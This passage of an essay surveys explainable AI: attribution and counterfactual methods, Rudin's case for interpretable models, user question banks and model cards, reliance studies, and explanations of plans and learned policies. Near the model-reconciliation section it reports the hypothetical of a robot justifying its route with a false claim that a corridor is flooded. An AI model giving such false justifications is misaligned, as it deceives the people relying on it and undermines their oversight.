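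Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes only what a decision depends on, and give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. If a bank's model favoured Capricorns, "you would have got the loan if you had been born in early January" would be a correct explanation of a ridiculous decision. Attribution has a less obvious version of this problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan model that uses age only to remove its effects from other variables. An attribution method may then report age as important, although age has no direct relationship with default.

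An explanation can still make a knowledgeable person suspicious of a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. LIME's explanations helped the researchers find the problem, but they needed a count of the training data to establish what had gone wrong. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large-scale statistics to work better than explanations of individual decisions for systematic bias.

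### Tests of faithfulness and stability

Even within these limits, an explanation may be wrong about f. This is hard to test because nobody has the true explanation of a black box for comparison, so researchers rely on indirect checks.

One such check is to delete the features that an explanation marks as important and see whether the model gets worse. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that chose scanning protocols in neuroradiology. Deleting the words with the highest attributions sharply reduced the classifier's performance, so those words did matter to it. But expert reviewers found that the attributions often missed the clinically decisive terms and favoured generic ones. The model may really have relied on generic words, in which case the attributions were faithful and the model was poor. Afroogh and colleagues first take the reviewers'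 finding as a sign that the attributions misrepresented the model's reasoning, but later concede that the study cannot settle whether the attributions or the model was at fault.

Randomisation gives a clearer answer. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues, who scrambled the parameters of image classifiers and also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. Some methods that highlight the important parts of an image, notably Guided BackProp, produced much the same pictures as before. If a method's output barely changes when the model's learning is destroyed, that output cannot show what the model learned. The result counts against particular methods based on a network's gradients, but it is not direct evidence about LIME or Shapley values.

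The main worry about LIME is stability, meaning whether similar inputs, or repeated runs on the same input, yield similar explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues called their method fairly robust to sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and finds that the random choice of altered versions is one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's output. Wachter and colleagues found that local models of this kind could give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when f had only one variable. Afroogh and colleagues add that explanation models tend to be less accurate near the boundary between two decisions. Applicants like Bob, who narrowly miss approval, are near that boundary and have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

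The most recent numerical comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because its scores are ratings, not measurements. In 2026, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods from 1 to 5. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers revised every one after reading the literature. On reporting only features that influence the output, LIME got 2, while SHAP and DiCE, a counterfactual method, got 5. On stability, SHAP got 4, and LIME and DiCE got 1. SHAP's top scores are for exact Shapley values, which banks whose models use dozens of features will rarely be able to compute.

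The low stability score for DiCE matters less for faithfulness than the same score for LIME, because anyone with access to f can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application and seeing whether f approves it. If Bob and a neighbour with almost the same finances get different advice, both may be given true advice, although the neighbour could reasonably complain of unequal treatment.

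### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should not use black boxes for serious decisions. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be a readable model that computes the same thing, and the bank could use it instead. An explanation of a genuine black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which person. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the explanation is the computation itself.

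She adds that even close agreement can mislead. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. If so, the linear model could reproduce the scores fairly well and still be wrong about how COMPAS computes them.

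Rudin calls the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, a myth for data that come as tables of meaningful features. In a case close to Bob's, the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in 2018 that asked entrants to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and a team that included her won a prize with one. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy by more than the choice of algorithm did.

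For rearrest, she offers a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm found the list by minimising

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

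so that with λ = 0.01, for example, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The comparison shows less than it seems to about complex models, since Rudin herself believes COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. But she also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods did about as well as interpretable ones on the same task.

Rudin's general argument is that a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one. She presents this as a suspicion, not a proof, and even if a readable model exists, it may be very hard to find. She concedes that building one takes more computation and expertise than training a black box.

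The strongest reply is that for many tasks nobody knows of such a model. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, say that models are mostly complicated because the problems are. A few rules about age and prior offences can capture most of the useful information in a criminal record, but no comparable list of rules about pixels will identify a bird. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network with an extra layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It labels a bird a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. She reports that such networks have so far been about as accurate as the networks they were built from. However, the network learns its measure of similarity in layers as opaque as before, so a person can see which parts it matched but not why they scored as similar.

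Some interpretable models may be missing because few people have looked for them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) claims that most people who use machine learning never attempt one. Rudin's more modest policy proposal would help test this by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The FICO result suggests that a bank would often struggle to justify a black box for credit scoring. However, being able to read a model would not tell the bank whether its data were sound, as the rule about asthma and pneumonia showed.

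### Whether to abandon post-hoc explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI* extends Rudin's argument from high-stakes decisions to post-hoc explanation in general. Its nearly fifty authors include Varshney, who called a broad view of explainability necessary in a chapter with Liao. Afroogh and colleagues criticize only the narrow view, specifically post-hoc explanations meant to give users trust in complex models.

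Their central argument is that post-hoc explanation is either unnecessary or never ends. A model, M2, is meant to explain a black box, M1. If M2 matches M1 completely and faithfully, M1 was never a black box and needed no explaining. If it doesn't, the relation between the two models is itself obscure, and explaining it requires a third model, M3, which raises the same problem.

Neither half of the dilemma is convincing. People can use an approximation without another explanation if they have an estimate of its error, and Ribeiro and colleagues proposed measuring LIME's fit on its own samples and showing users the result. An explanation can also be right about one output without matching the whole model. Bob's counterfactual is exactly true of f, though he could not use it to score anybody else. The dilemma also comes partly from the paper's definitions, which describe explainable AI as producing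 second models that are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

That charge does not fit current practice very well, though it fits LIME much better. Sovrano and colleagues selected ten methods, mostly for how often recent surveys cite them, and four of the ten do not build a stand-in for f. Two of these plot how f's own outputs change as one feature varies, and the other two search for altered or reduced inputs, as DiCE does.

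Afroogh and colleagues also support their argument with a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, whose accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI that came with explanations. As they report it, the study shows that explanations did not protect the clinicians from a biased model, but not that the explanations did harm, because the drop includes the effect of the biased predictions.

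The paper proposes replacing post-hoc explanation with verification, in which qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes and then certify it. It compares this to acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have used safely for decades although its mechanism is still not fully understood. Work on readable models and technical analysis for developers would continue. Verification is sensible for a bank deciding whether to rely on f, and it supplies information that attributions and counterfactuals omit. But it would not tell Bob why the bank refused him or what would change the decision, and European law already gives him a right to at least the reason. The broad sense of explainable AI has always included information about performance, such as test results and certificates, so much of what the paper calls moving beyond the field is a move from the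 narrow sense to the broad one.

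## The broad sense: explaining data, performance and limits

Broadening explainable AI requires deciding what else people need to know. To investigate this, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM, whose job includes finding out what customers want to understand about the company's AI products. They first wrote a "question bank", a list of questions users might ask about an AI system, so that they would have something specific to discuss.

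### From techniques to questions

Liao and colleagues started from the techniques, using an existing survey that divided post-hoc methods into those that describe a whole model, those that explain one output, and those that show how the output changes with the input. They added methods that explain by giving examples, then worked out which user questions each kind of method could answer.

Liao and colleagues drew their questions from work by Lim and Dey, who in 2009 crowdsourced questions about context-aware software and sorted them into "intelligibility types". Context-aware software responds to its user's surroundings, such as a phone that silences itself during a meeting. Four types (how, why, why not and what if) applied directly to trained models. Liao and colleagues found two more questions that XAI methods could answer: what would have to change for the model to give a different output,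 and how much could change without altering the output.

All six belong to the narrow sense. Liao and colleagues then added three categories that none of the listed methods covered, for questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance. These also come largely from Lim and Dey, whose types included input, output and certainty, but the meanings changed. Lim and Dey used "input" for whatever a context-aware program senses at the time, while Liao and colleagues use it for training data. Performance concerns all of a model's outputs, rather than the certainty of one. Still, researchers were collecting questions about certainty seven years before LIME appeared, so this part of the broad sense is older than the best-known narrow techniques.

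| Category | Example from the loan case | Do narrow methods answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How | What general logic does the model follow? | Yes, with a simple imitation model or overall feature weights |
| Why | Why did the model refuse Bob? | Yes, with a feature attribution |
| Why not | Why did it not approve him? | Yes, with a counterfactual |
| How to be that | What would Bob have to change to get the loan? | Yes, with a counterfactual |
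| How to still be this | How much more debt could an approved applicant take on? | Yes, with rules that hold near that applicant |
| What if | What would Bob score if he earned $45,000? | Yes, by querying the model again |
| Data | Which borrowers do the training records cover? | No |
| Output | What should a loan officer do with a score of 0.40? | No |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong, and about whom? | No |

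In the interviews, most designers picked a product they knew, listed the questions its users asked, and then went through the categories on cards. Of the 170 user questions in their answers, 124 fitted the nine categories and 22 made sense only for a particular product. The remaining 24 went into an extra group, which includes questions about how a system changes over time and what its terms mean.

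*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) builds a design method around the question bank, which it describes as being for explaining supervised machine-learning systems.

### What the designers reported

Designers often ranked questions about single outputs near the top, and such questions came up for every product. Users mostly asked them to find out why the system had not done what they expected. Attributions explain this poorly. One designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, complained that LIME would attribute an item's poor prospects to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would have done better.

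The people interested in a model's general logic were mainly those with a background in AI or data analysis and those who could adjust the model or its data. Counterfactual questions ranked low, and the designers could recall only three of them. Few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations at the time, so users may not have known to ask for them.

Users asked about training data mainly when deciding whether a system was good enough to adopt. They chiefly wanted to know about the data's flaws, including how small the sample was, which groups it missed and whether it would carry over to a new setting. They also often asked about the output, but were more interested in how to use it and what the system could do than in a technical description, which they seldom wanted.

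Surprisingly, designers repeatedly ranked performance lowest, especially for users without a background in AI. Many hesitated to show accuracy figures, which laypeople might misread and which can differ from the accuracy people experience in use. They also repeatedly dismissed confidence scores. One designer observed that people normally let each other know when they are unsure but never attach a number to it, and called a score of 67 percent "a stupid and hard to use metric".

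Liao and Varshney cite the question bank as evidence for defining explainable AI broadly. The interviews support including data and output well, but the support for including performance is less clear. The designers objected mostly to performance figures, and still thought users should understand a model's limitations, including which kind of mistake its developers had chosen to tolerate. For example, doctors will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumour, and an overall accuracy figure does not show that choice. The evidence is also second-hand, since designers at one company were reporting what their users ask, mostly about products for high-stakes work.

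### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

Developers usually answer questions about data, output and performance in writing, often using one of three well-known templates. The people who assemble a dataset fill in a datasheet, the developers who train a model write a model card, and the supplier of a finished AI service provides a FactSheet covering the whole service. IBM researchers proposed the FactSheet, modelling it on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard.

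| Field | Document | Question it answers in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the records describe, and who is missing | Datasheet | Data: are there borrowers like Bob? |
| How people collected and cleaned the records | Datasheet | Data: why are there no outcomes for rejected applicants? |
| Intended and unsuitable uses | Model card | Output: may the bank also use the score for mortgages? |
| Test results, overall and by group | Model card | Performance: about whom is the model wrong most often? |
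| Purpose of the service | FactSheet | Output: does the service make the decision or only advise? |
| Safety and security checks | FactSheet | Performance: what happens when an application is unlike any in the training data? |

The people who write these documents are describing their own work, and they may leave a field vague or empty. A bank that buys a model would therefore benefit from repeating the tests on data from its own past customers.

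Each document is also the same for every applicant. One of the IBM designers similarly called explanations of data and output "static" and said that users want them early on, not with every transaction. A confidence score changes with each applicant, as an attribution does, but it gives no reason for the decision.

### Bob's refusal with the extra information

No datasheet or test result would change the feature attribution for Bob's refusal, but either could change what people conclude from the refusal.

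Suppose Bob is self-employed, and the bank tests the model on past loans that it kept out of the training data. Among borrowers who repaid, the model would have refused 800 of 8,000 employees, or 10 percent, and 45 of 150 self-employed people, or 30 percent. The model uses only income and debts, so self-employment could not appear in any attribution. From the error rates, the regulator would see that the model refuses self-employed people who would repay three times as often as employees who would. The developer would also know where to look for the cause, which might be that one year's income is a poor guide to the finances of someone whose earnings vary from year to year. Bob would learn that the model often refuses people like him who would have repaid, which gives him a good reason to ask for a human review.

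How far anyone can trust those rates depends on the coverage of the data. With 150 self-employed borrowers, the true rate for that group probably lies between about 23 and 38 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). If there were only ten such borrowers and the model refused three, the measured rate would still be 30 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and the gap between the groups could be chance. The regulator could conclude only that the bank does not know how well its model works for the self-employed, and the developer would need more records before trying another algorithm. Even a large sample would leave out the people the bank used to turn away.

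Bob's score of 0.40 means that the model estimates a 60 percent chance that he will default. If the scores are well calibrated, four in ten applicants with Bob's score would repay, but the bank refuses everyone with that score and sends them the same letter as an applicant who scores 0.05. If Bob knew his score, he could see that his case was borderline. The developer could have a loan officer read every application that scores between 0.40 and 0.60. The regulator should first ask for evidence that the scores are calibrated for the self-employed in particular, because scores can be right on average for all applicants but too low for one group.

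### Whether people rely on the model better

Uncertainty information is useful only if people can act on a number such as 60 percent. Its supporters hope it will help people follow a model when the model is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance or calibrated trust. Attributions have the same purpose, so they can be an alternative to uncertainty information.

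*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared them directly. In the study, 72 online workers predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 trials, a worker made a prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Half of the workers also saw how confident the model was, and they switched to its prediction noticeably more often when its confidence was above 80 percent. The other workers switched about equally often whether the model was confident or not. The published statistics imply a partial eta squared of about 0.20 for this difference between the groups' patterns, which is a large effect by the usual standards. It means that the difference accounts for about a fifth of the variation once other factors are set aside.

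In a second experiment, nine new participants saw Shapley contributions as coloured bars instead of the confidence score. They switched about as often as people who had seen neither (p = 0.66), and no more often when the model was confident. Zhang and colleagues had expected no bar to stand out in uncertain cases, which would make people more cautious. The comparison had only nine people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from attributions.

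Neither kind of information made the final predictions more accurate. In the first experiment, people alone were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent. The cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, whose own answers were no better than the model's, so relying on it less in those cases did not help. Sending Bob's application to a loan officer will therefore help the bank only if the officer has knowledge that the model lacks.

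*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) used far larger groups, of about 100 people per condition, to test whether explanations help people who already see a model's confidence score. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The model was about as accurate as the participants, at 84 percent on the reviews and 65 percent on the law questions. Most earlier studies in which explanations improved decisions had used models much more accurate than people. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the model 87 percent, and people with the model's help 75 percent. When the gap is that wide, anything that makes people defer to the model will improve their results, even if they defer just as readily when it is wrong.

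When people and the model were about equally accurate, people who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence did better than either people or the model alone. Adding explanations did not improve their results further. In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting the words behind the model's answer made people slightly more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the main experiment had similar results. The effect was weaker when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. These results are good evidence against adding the usual attributions to a confidence score. They are weaker evidence for showing the score itself, because every group that received recommendations also saw the scores.

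People do not always make better use of a model when they can read it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the model's coefficients. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than the others did, even though the model's predictions were better than their own.

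The participants also priced two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model badly overvalued. Those who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted these participants. In the fourth experiment, they added a note for some participants pointing out that such apartments were unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. They did not test confidence scores, but the note described a likely limit of the model and seems to have offset the harmful effect of showing the coefficients.

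The most recent results are less encouraging for uncertainty information. In a study of people answering questions with AI companions, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but the quality of its explanation substantially affected whether they did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave about 200 participants an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, and their reported reliance on the AI was also similar. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (partial eta squared 0.12), but explaining its uncertainty had no measurable effect. However, these results were self-reported, and Zhang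 and colleagues measured switching because self-reports can be a poor guide to behaviour.

An overall accuracy figure may help people even less. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) told participants that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right 49.8 percent of the time. When they also saw explanations, they were right 48.8 percent of the time and more confident. They would probably have done better by accepting every answer, so they relied on the AI too little despite knowing its record.

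The experiments support only part of the claim for uncertainty information. A well-calibrated confidence score can make people more selective about when they follow a model. Attributions mostly have not done this, and they sometimes encourage people to accept the model's mistakes. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) also cites an older study of automated decision aids, in which McGuirl and Sarter found that continually updated confidence information improved trust calibration. But the only experiment covered here that directly compares confidence scores with attributions was very small, and its participants became more selective without becoming more accurate.

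Explanations may work better when they describe a system's limits. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations that showed where and why an AI might fail improved people's reliance more than generic accounts of its reasoning. Such explanations would also suit people who dislike bare numbers, as the IBM designers did. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a study in which participants ranked an explanation as the worst when it gave only a confidence level, without showing how the system had reached it. A bank might therefore do better to tell a loan officer that the model was trained on few self-employed borrowers than to print "60 percent" beside Bob's name.

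### Notes from earlier users

Liao and colleagues found that some users might also want to know about other people's experience with a system. In 2021, Ehsan and colleagues proposed a similar idea, which they called social transparency. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes it as displaying, with an AI's output, a record of who did what, when and why. In its example, an AI suggests a price for a sale, and a salesperson might see that a colleague rejected a similar suggestion a month earlier because the customer was about to sign a larger order.

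The loan officer reading Bob's application might find a note that in March another officer overrode the model for a self-employed applicant, because her income had dropped only while she was on parental leave. The note falls outside all nine categories, since it contains nothing about the model's workings, training data or error rate. But it could give the loan officer relevant knowledge that the model did not have. People in Zhang and colleagues' experiment lacked such knowledge.

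Social transparency also has weaknesses that an error rate does not. Officers may record the reasons that look best or follow one another's mistakes, and a few memorable cases can mislead. It would need testing for these weaknesses before a bank relied on it.

The proposal requires no change to the AI and works equally well with readable and opaque models. It also works without a trained model. If the night porter had cancelled the delivery robot's lift trip because the doors kept sticking, a note giving that reason would be just as useful to the nurse.

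## Explaining plans, learned policies and robots

When a delivery robot takes a detour and no porter has left a note explaining why, the nurse has to get the reason from the robot. If planning software chose the route, the explanation has to cover a whole plan, in which many steps make sense only because of later ones. Researchers in explainable planning study how to produce such explanations.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, define a planning problem by a few components, which for the robot would be:

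- States: every situation the robot could be in, including its position, its load and which doors are open.
- Actions: what it can do, such as moving along a corridor or riding a lift.
- A transition function: for each action in each state, the state that follows and the cost of the action, for example in minutes.
- A starting state and a goal, such as having the medicine on the ward.

The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan that reaches the goal costs less. Planners usually describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and its effects. Riding a lift, for instance, requires a working lift and leaves the robot on another floor.

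*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that people ask about plans. They may want to know why the planner chose an action, why it did not choose a different one, why its choice is cheaper or safer than theirs, or why something is impossible. While a robot is carrying out the plan, they may also ask why it has to replan, or why it does not replan when something unexpected happens. The questions about replanning don't apply to a loan classifier, because it finishes its work as soon as it gives an output.

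According to the 2020 survey, an answer succeeds if it lets people verify that their alternative fails to reach the goal or is no better than the plan. People may not see this themselves because they cannot search through as many possibilities as a planner can, or because they understand the situation differently. Each obstacle calls for a different kind of explanation.

### Causal links and forced alternatives

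Suppose the robot stops at reception before going to the ward, and the nurse asks why. It stops there to collect a badge that opens the ward door, which it must pass through to deliver the medicine. A program can find this answer by following causal links, in which the effect of one action satisfies a precondition of a later one, until it reaches the goal.

Such links can be hard to spot in a long plan. Fox and colleagues give the example of a planner that reversed the current through a transformer in an electricity network early in the afternoon. It did this because high demand during the evening peak would leave the network too inflexible to change its configuration. They also warn against answers that state the obvious, such as "because it got me closer to the goal".

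People who ask why the robot did something often have an alternative in mind. If the nurse would have used the east lift, Fox and colleagues would answer in four steps:

1. Follow the original plan up to the point where the nurse disagrees with it.
2. Insert the nurse's action.
3. Have the planner complete the plan from the resulting state.
4. Compare the costs of the two plans.

If the original plan takes 5 minutes and the plan with the east lift takes 7, the answer is that using the east lift would have added two minutes. But the planner may complete the plan by sending the robot up in the east lift, straight back down, and then along the original route. The extra time would then come from a pointless lift ride, not from the route the nurse had in mind. Fox and colleagues consider forbidding the planner to return to the state where the nurse's action was inserted, but it could still rejoin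 the original plan a few steps later. They therefore suggest letting people insert several actions, with a new comparison after each.

The answer also depends on the measure used to compare the plans. The fastest plan may use more battery power, and people don't always say which they care about. Fox and colleagues propose re-evaluating both plans by the questioner's measure. If the original plan then does worse, the explanation is that the planner was minimising something else.

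*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question about a plan as a constraint on the planning problem. To answer "Why use the lift at all?", the planner solves the problem again with lifts banned. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, applies this idea to systems in which some quantities, such as speed or temperature, change continuously between decisions. His thesis covers eight kinds of question, including requests to replace an action, ban it, or delay it past a certain time.

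### When no plan exists

Explaining why there is no plan is harder. If the nurse asks the robot to open a locked door, a program can report the unmet precondition. But if no sequence of actions reaches the goal, the evidence is a search through every possibility, which Fox and colleagues call extremely challenging to turn into a short argument. One solution in the 2020 survey is to look for a change to the starting state that would make the problem solvable. The nurse would then learn that the robot could deliver the medicine if somebody unlocked the ward door.

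Another approach is to show which goals conflict. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both have to happen in the evening. These two goals form a minimal unsolvable subset, because no plan achieves both but a plan can achieve either one alone. A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the parent could drop to make the rest achievable, with none dropped unnecessarily. Here there are two such sets, one containing only the dinner and the other only the match. A parent who asks how to find time to cook therefore learns that they would have to give up the match.

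In this system, language models translate the parent's questions and the answers, while conventional planning algorithms work out the conflicts. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, people without training often struggled to think of questions. They used the explanations less than intended and asked only a narrow range of questions, so the designers added a component that suggests questions. Treating every explanation as the answer to a question has a practical weakness, since people who don't understand a plan may not know what to ask about it.

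A planner's failure to find a plan doesn't always mean that none exists. Sarwar points out that planning for systems with continuous quantities is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. His thesis offers a method for proving that no plan exists, but only within set bounds.

### Model reconciliation

Comparing travel times will not satisfy the nurse if the nurse and the robot have different models of the building. Suppose the direct corridor to the ward normally takes 3 minutes and a detour takes 5. The corridor is closed, and the robot's model includes this, so it takes the detour. The nurse thinks the corridor is open, so the robot seems to be wasting two minutes.

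Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed explaining such plans by correcting the user's model. Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the nurse's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The detour puzzles the nurse because

C(detour, M_H) = 5, but C*(M_H) = 3

A complete explanation is a set of corrections, all true according to M_R, that turns M_H into a model M′ in which C(detour, M′) = C*(M′). The detour is then the best plan in the nurse's corrected model as well.

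To see how a program finds the smallest such set, suppose the two models differ in four ways:

1. The corridor is closed, but the nurse thinks it is open.
2. A service passage, which would take 4 minutes, is unlocked, but the nurse thinks it is locked.
3. The service passage has steps that the robot cannot climb, which the nurse does not know.
4. The doors on the detour now open only with a badge. The nurse knows that the robot carries one, but has not heard about the new doors.

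The search starts from the nurse's model and tries one correction at a time. Telling the nurse about the unlocked passage, the steps or the badge doors leaves the corridor as the fastest route, at 3 minutes. Telling the nurse that the corridor is closed removes that route, and because the nurse still believes the passage is locked, the 5-minute detour becomes the fastest plan and the search stops. If no single correction had worked, the program would have tried pairs of corrections.

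Chakraborti and colleagues compare this explanation with three others:

| Type of explanation | What it includes | What the nurse hears |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | All four facts |
| Plan patch | Differences that concern actions in the plan | The badge doors |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | The closed corridor |
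| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that keep it optimal whatever else the user learns about the robot's model | The closed corridor and the steps |

The plan patch leaves out the one fact the nurse needs, because that fact is about the corridor, which is not part of the plan. The minimally complete explanation is the shortest that works, but it may stop working later. If the nurse finds the service passage unlocked, the 4-minute route through it will make the detour look wrong again. Mentioning the steps from the start prevents this.

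The method shortened explanations a lot in some tests but little in others. In a standard block-stacking test problem, the models differed in ten ways and the smallest complete explanations needed only two or three corrections. In a logistics problem with five differences, the smallest complete explanations needed four or five. The search also slows down quickly as the number of differences grows. On the blocks problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and from 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten.

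Chakraborti and colleagues also made two assumptions that rarely hold in a hospital: that the robot has the nurse's full model, and that the nurse can work out the best plan from any model as well as a planner can. They acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn the user's model.

They also raise an ethical problem. If designers dropped the rule that every correction must be true in the robot's model, the same search could produce false statements that justify the robot's plan. For example, the robot could justify its detour just as well by falsely telling the nurse that the corridor was flooded.

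### What people did with the corrections

In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method in a mock search-and-rescue task. In the first of two studies, 22 participants played a robot with an accurate map of a damaged building. They had to justify 12 plans to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. The 12 participants with no limit on how much they could say mostly marked every difference. The other ten, whom the researchers asked to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people do produce such explanations unprompted, but mainly when they have to be brief. Some participants also compared the plan's cost with that of other routes, which corrections to a map do not include.

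In the second study, 27 people played the commander outside the building and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, usually lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked were mostly right. The study had no comparison group without the option of an explanation, so it shows that people can use such corrections but not how much the corrections improve their judgement.

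Even when the plan was the best one on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the penalties and partly to the effort of checking a plan, since people are not perfect planners. This is evidence against the assumption that a plan is puzzling only when the models differ. The nurse might have the right map and still need to see the cost of the east lift.

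A robot can sometimes avoid explaining by doing what people expect. In the 2018 experiments, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that matched people's expectations needed none but had a cost of 16, almost three times that of the best plans. In the nurse's case no such plan exists, because the expected route is closed.

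### Policies learned from reward

These methods all rely on a written description of the actions and their effects. A reinforcement learning agent needs no such description and learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and may receive a numerical reward. The goal of training is a policy, often a neural network, that collects as much reward as possible over time.

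Like a classifier, a policy maps an input to an output, in this case a state to an action. Developers can therefore apply the narrow techniques to it, for example by producing a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the camera image that most affected the action. Suppose a delivery robot with a learned policy turns left at a junction, and the map highlights a trolley on the right. A nurse who sees the map learns that the trolley mattered, but not where the robot is going or what it would have risked by turning right. A robot heading to the ward and one heading to its charging point might both turn left because of the trolley, and their saliency maps could be identical.

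Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, trace this problem to a difference between supervised and reinforcement learning. A classifier treats each case as separate, whereas an agent's action helps determine its next state. The reason for an action may therefore lie several steps in the future, where a map of the present image cannot show it. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that people draw highly subjective conclusions from saliency maps. In the papers they reviewed, researchers mostly either made up an explanation after seeing the map or used the map to assess an explanation they already had.

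Reward decomposition deals with consequences more directly. Many agents estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Before training, the designer splits the reward into components with a clear meaning, such as speed and safety. The agent then learns a separate value for each component c, and these add up to the total:

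Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

At the junction, the values might be:

| Action | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Right | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Left minus right | −2 | +4 | +2 |

The robot turns left because left is safer. Turning left scores 2 lower on speed than turning right but 4 higher on safety, so its total is 2 higher. If only speed counted, the robot would have turned right.

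Because these values cover everything the agent expects to happen later, the table gives some information about consequences that a saliency map omits. But it does not describe those consequences, so the −1 could stand for a likely bump with the trolley or a small chance of falling down some stairs. The values are also only estimates, and the −1 may be badly wrong if the robot seldom turned right in training, although the table would still correctly explain why the robot turned left. Milani and colleagues suggest combining the method with techniques that find the training experiences behind each estimate, so that developers would know what to change.

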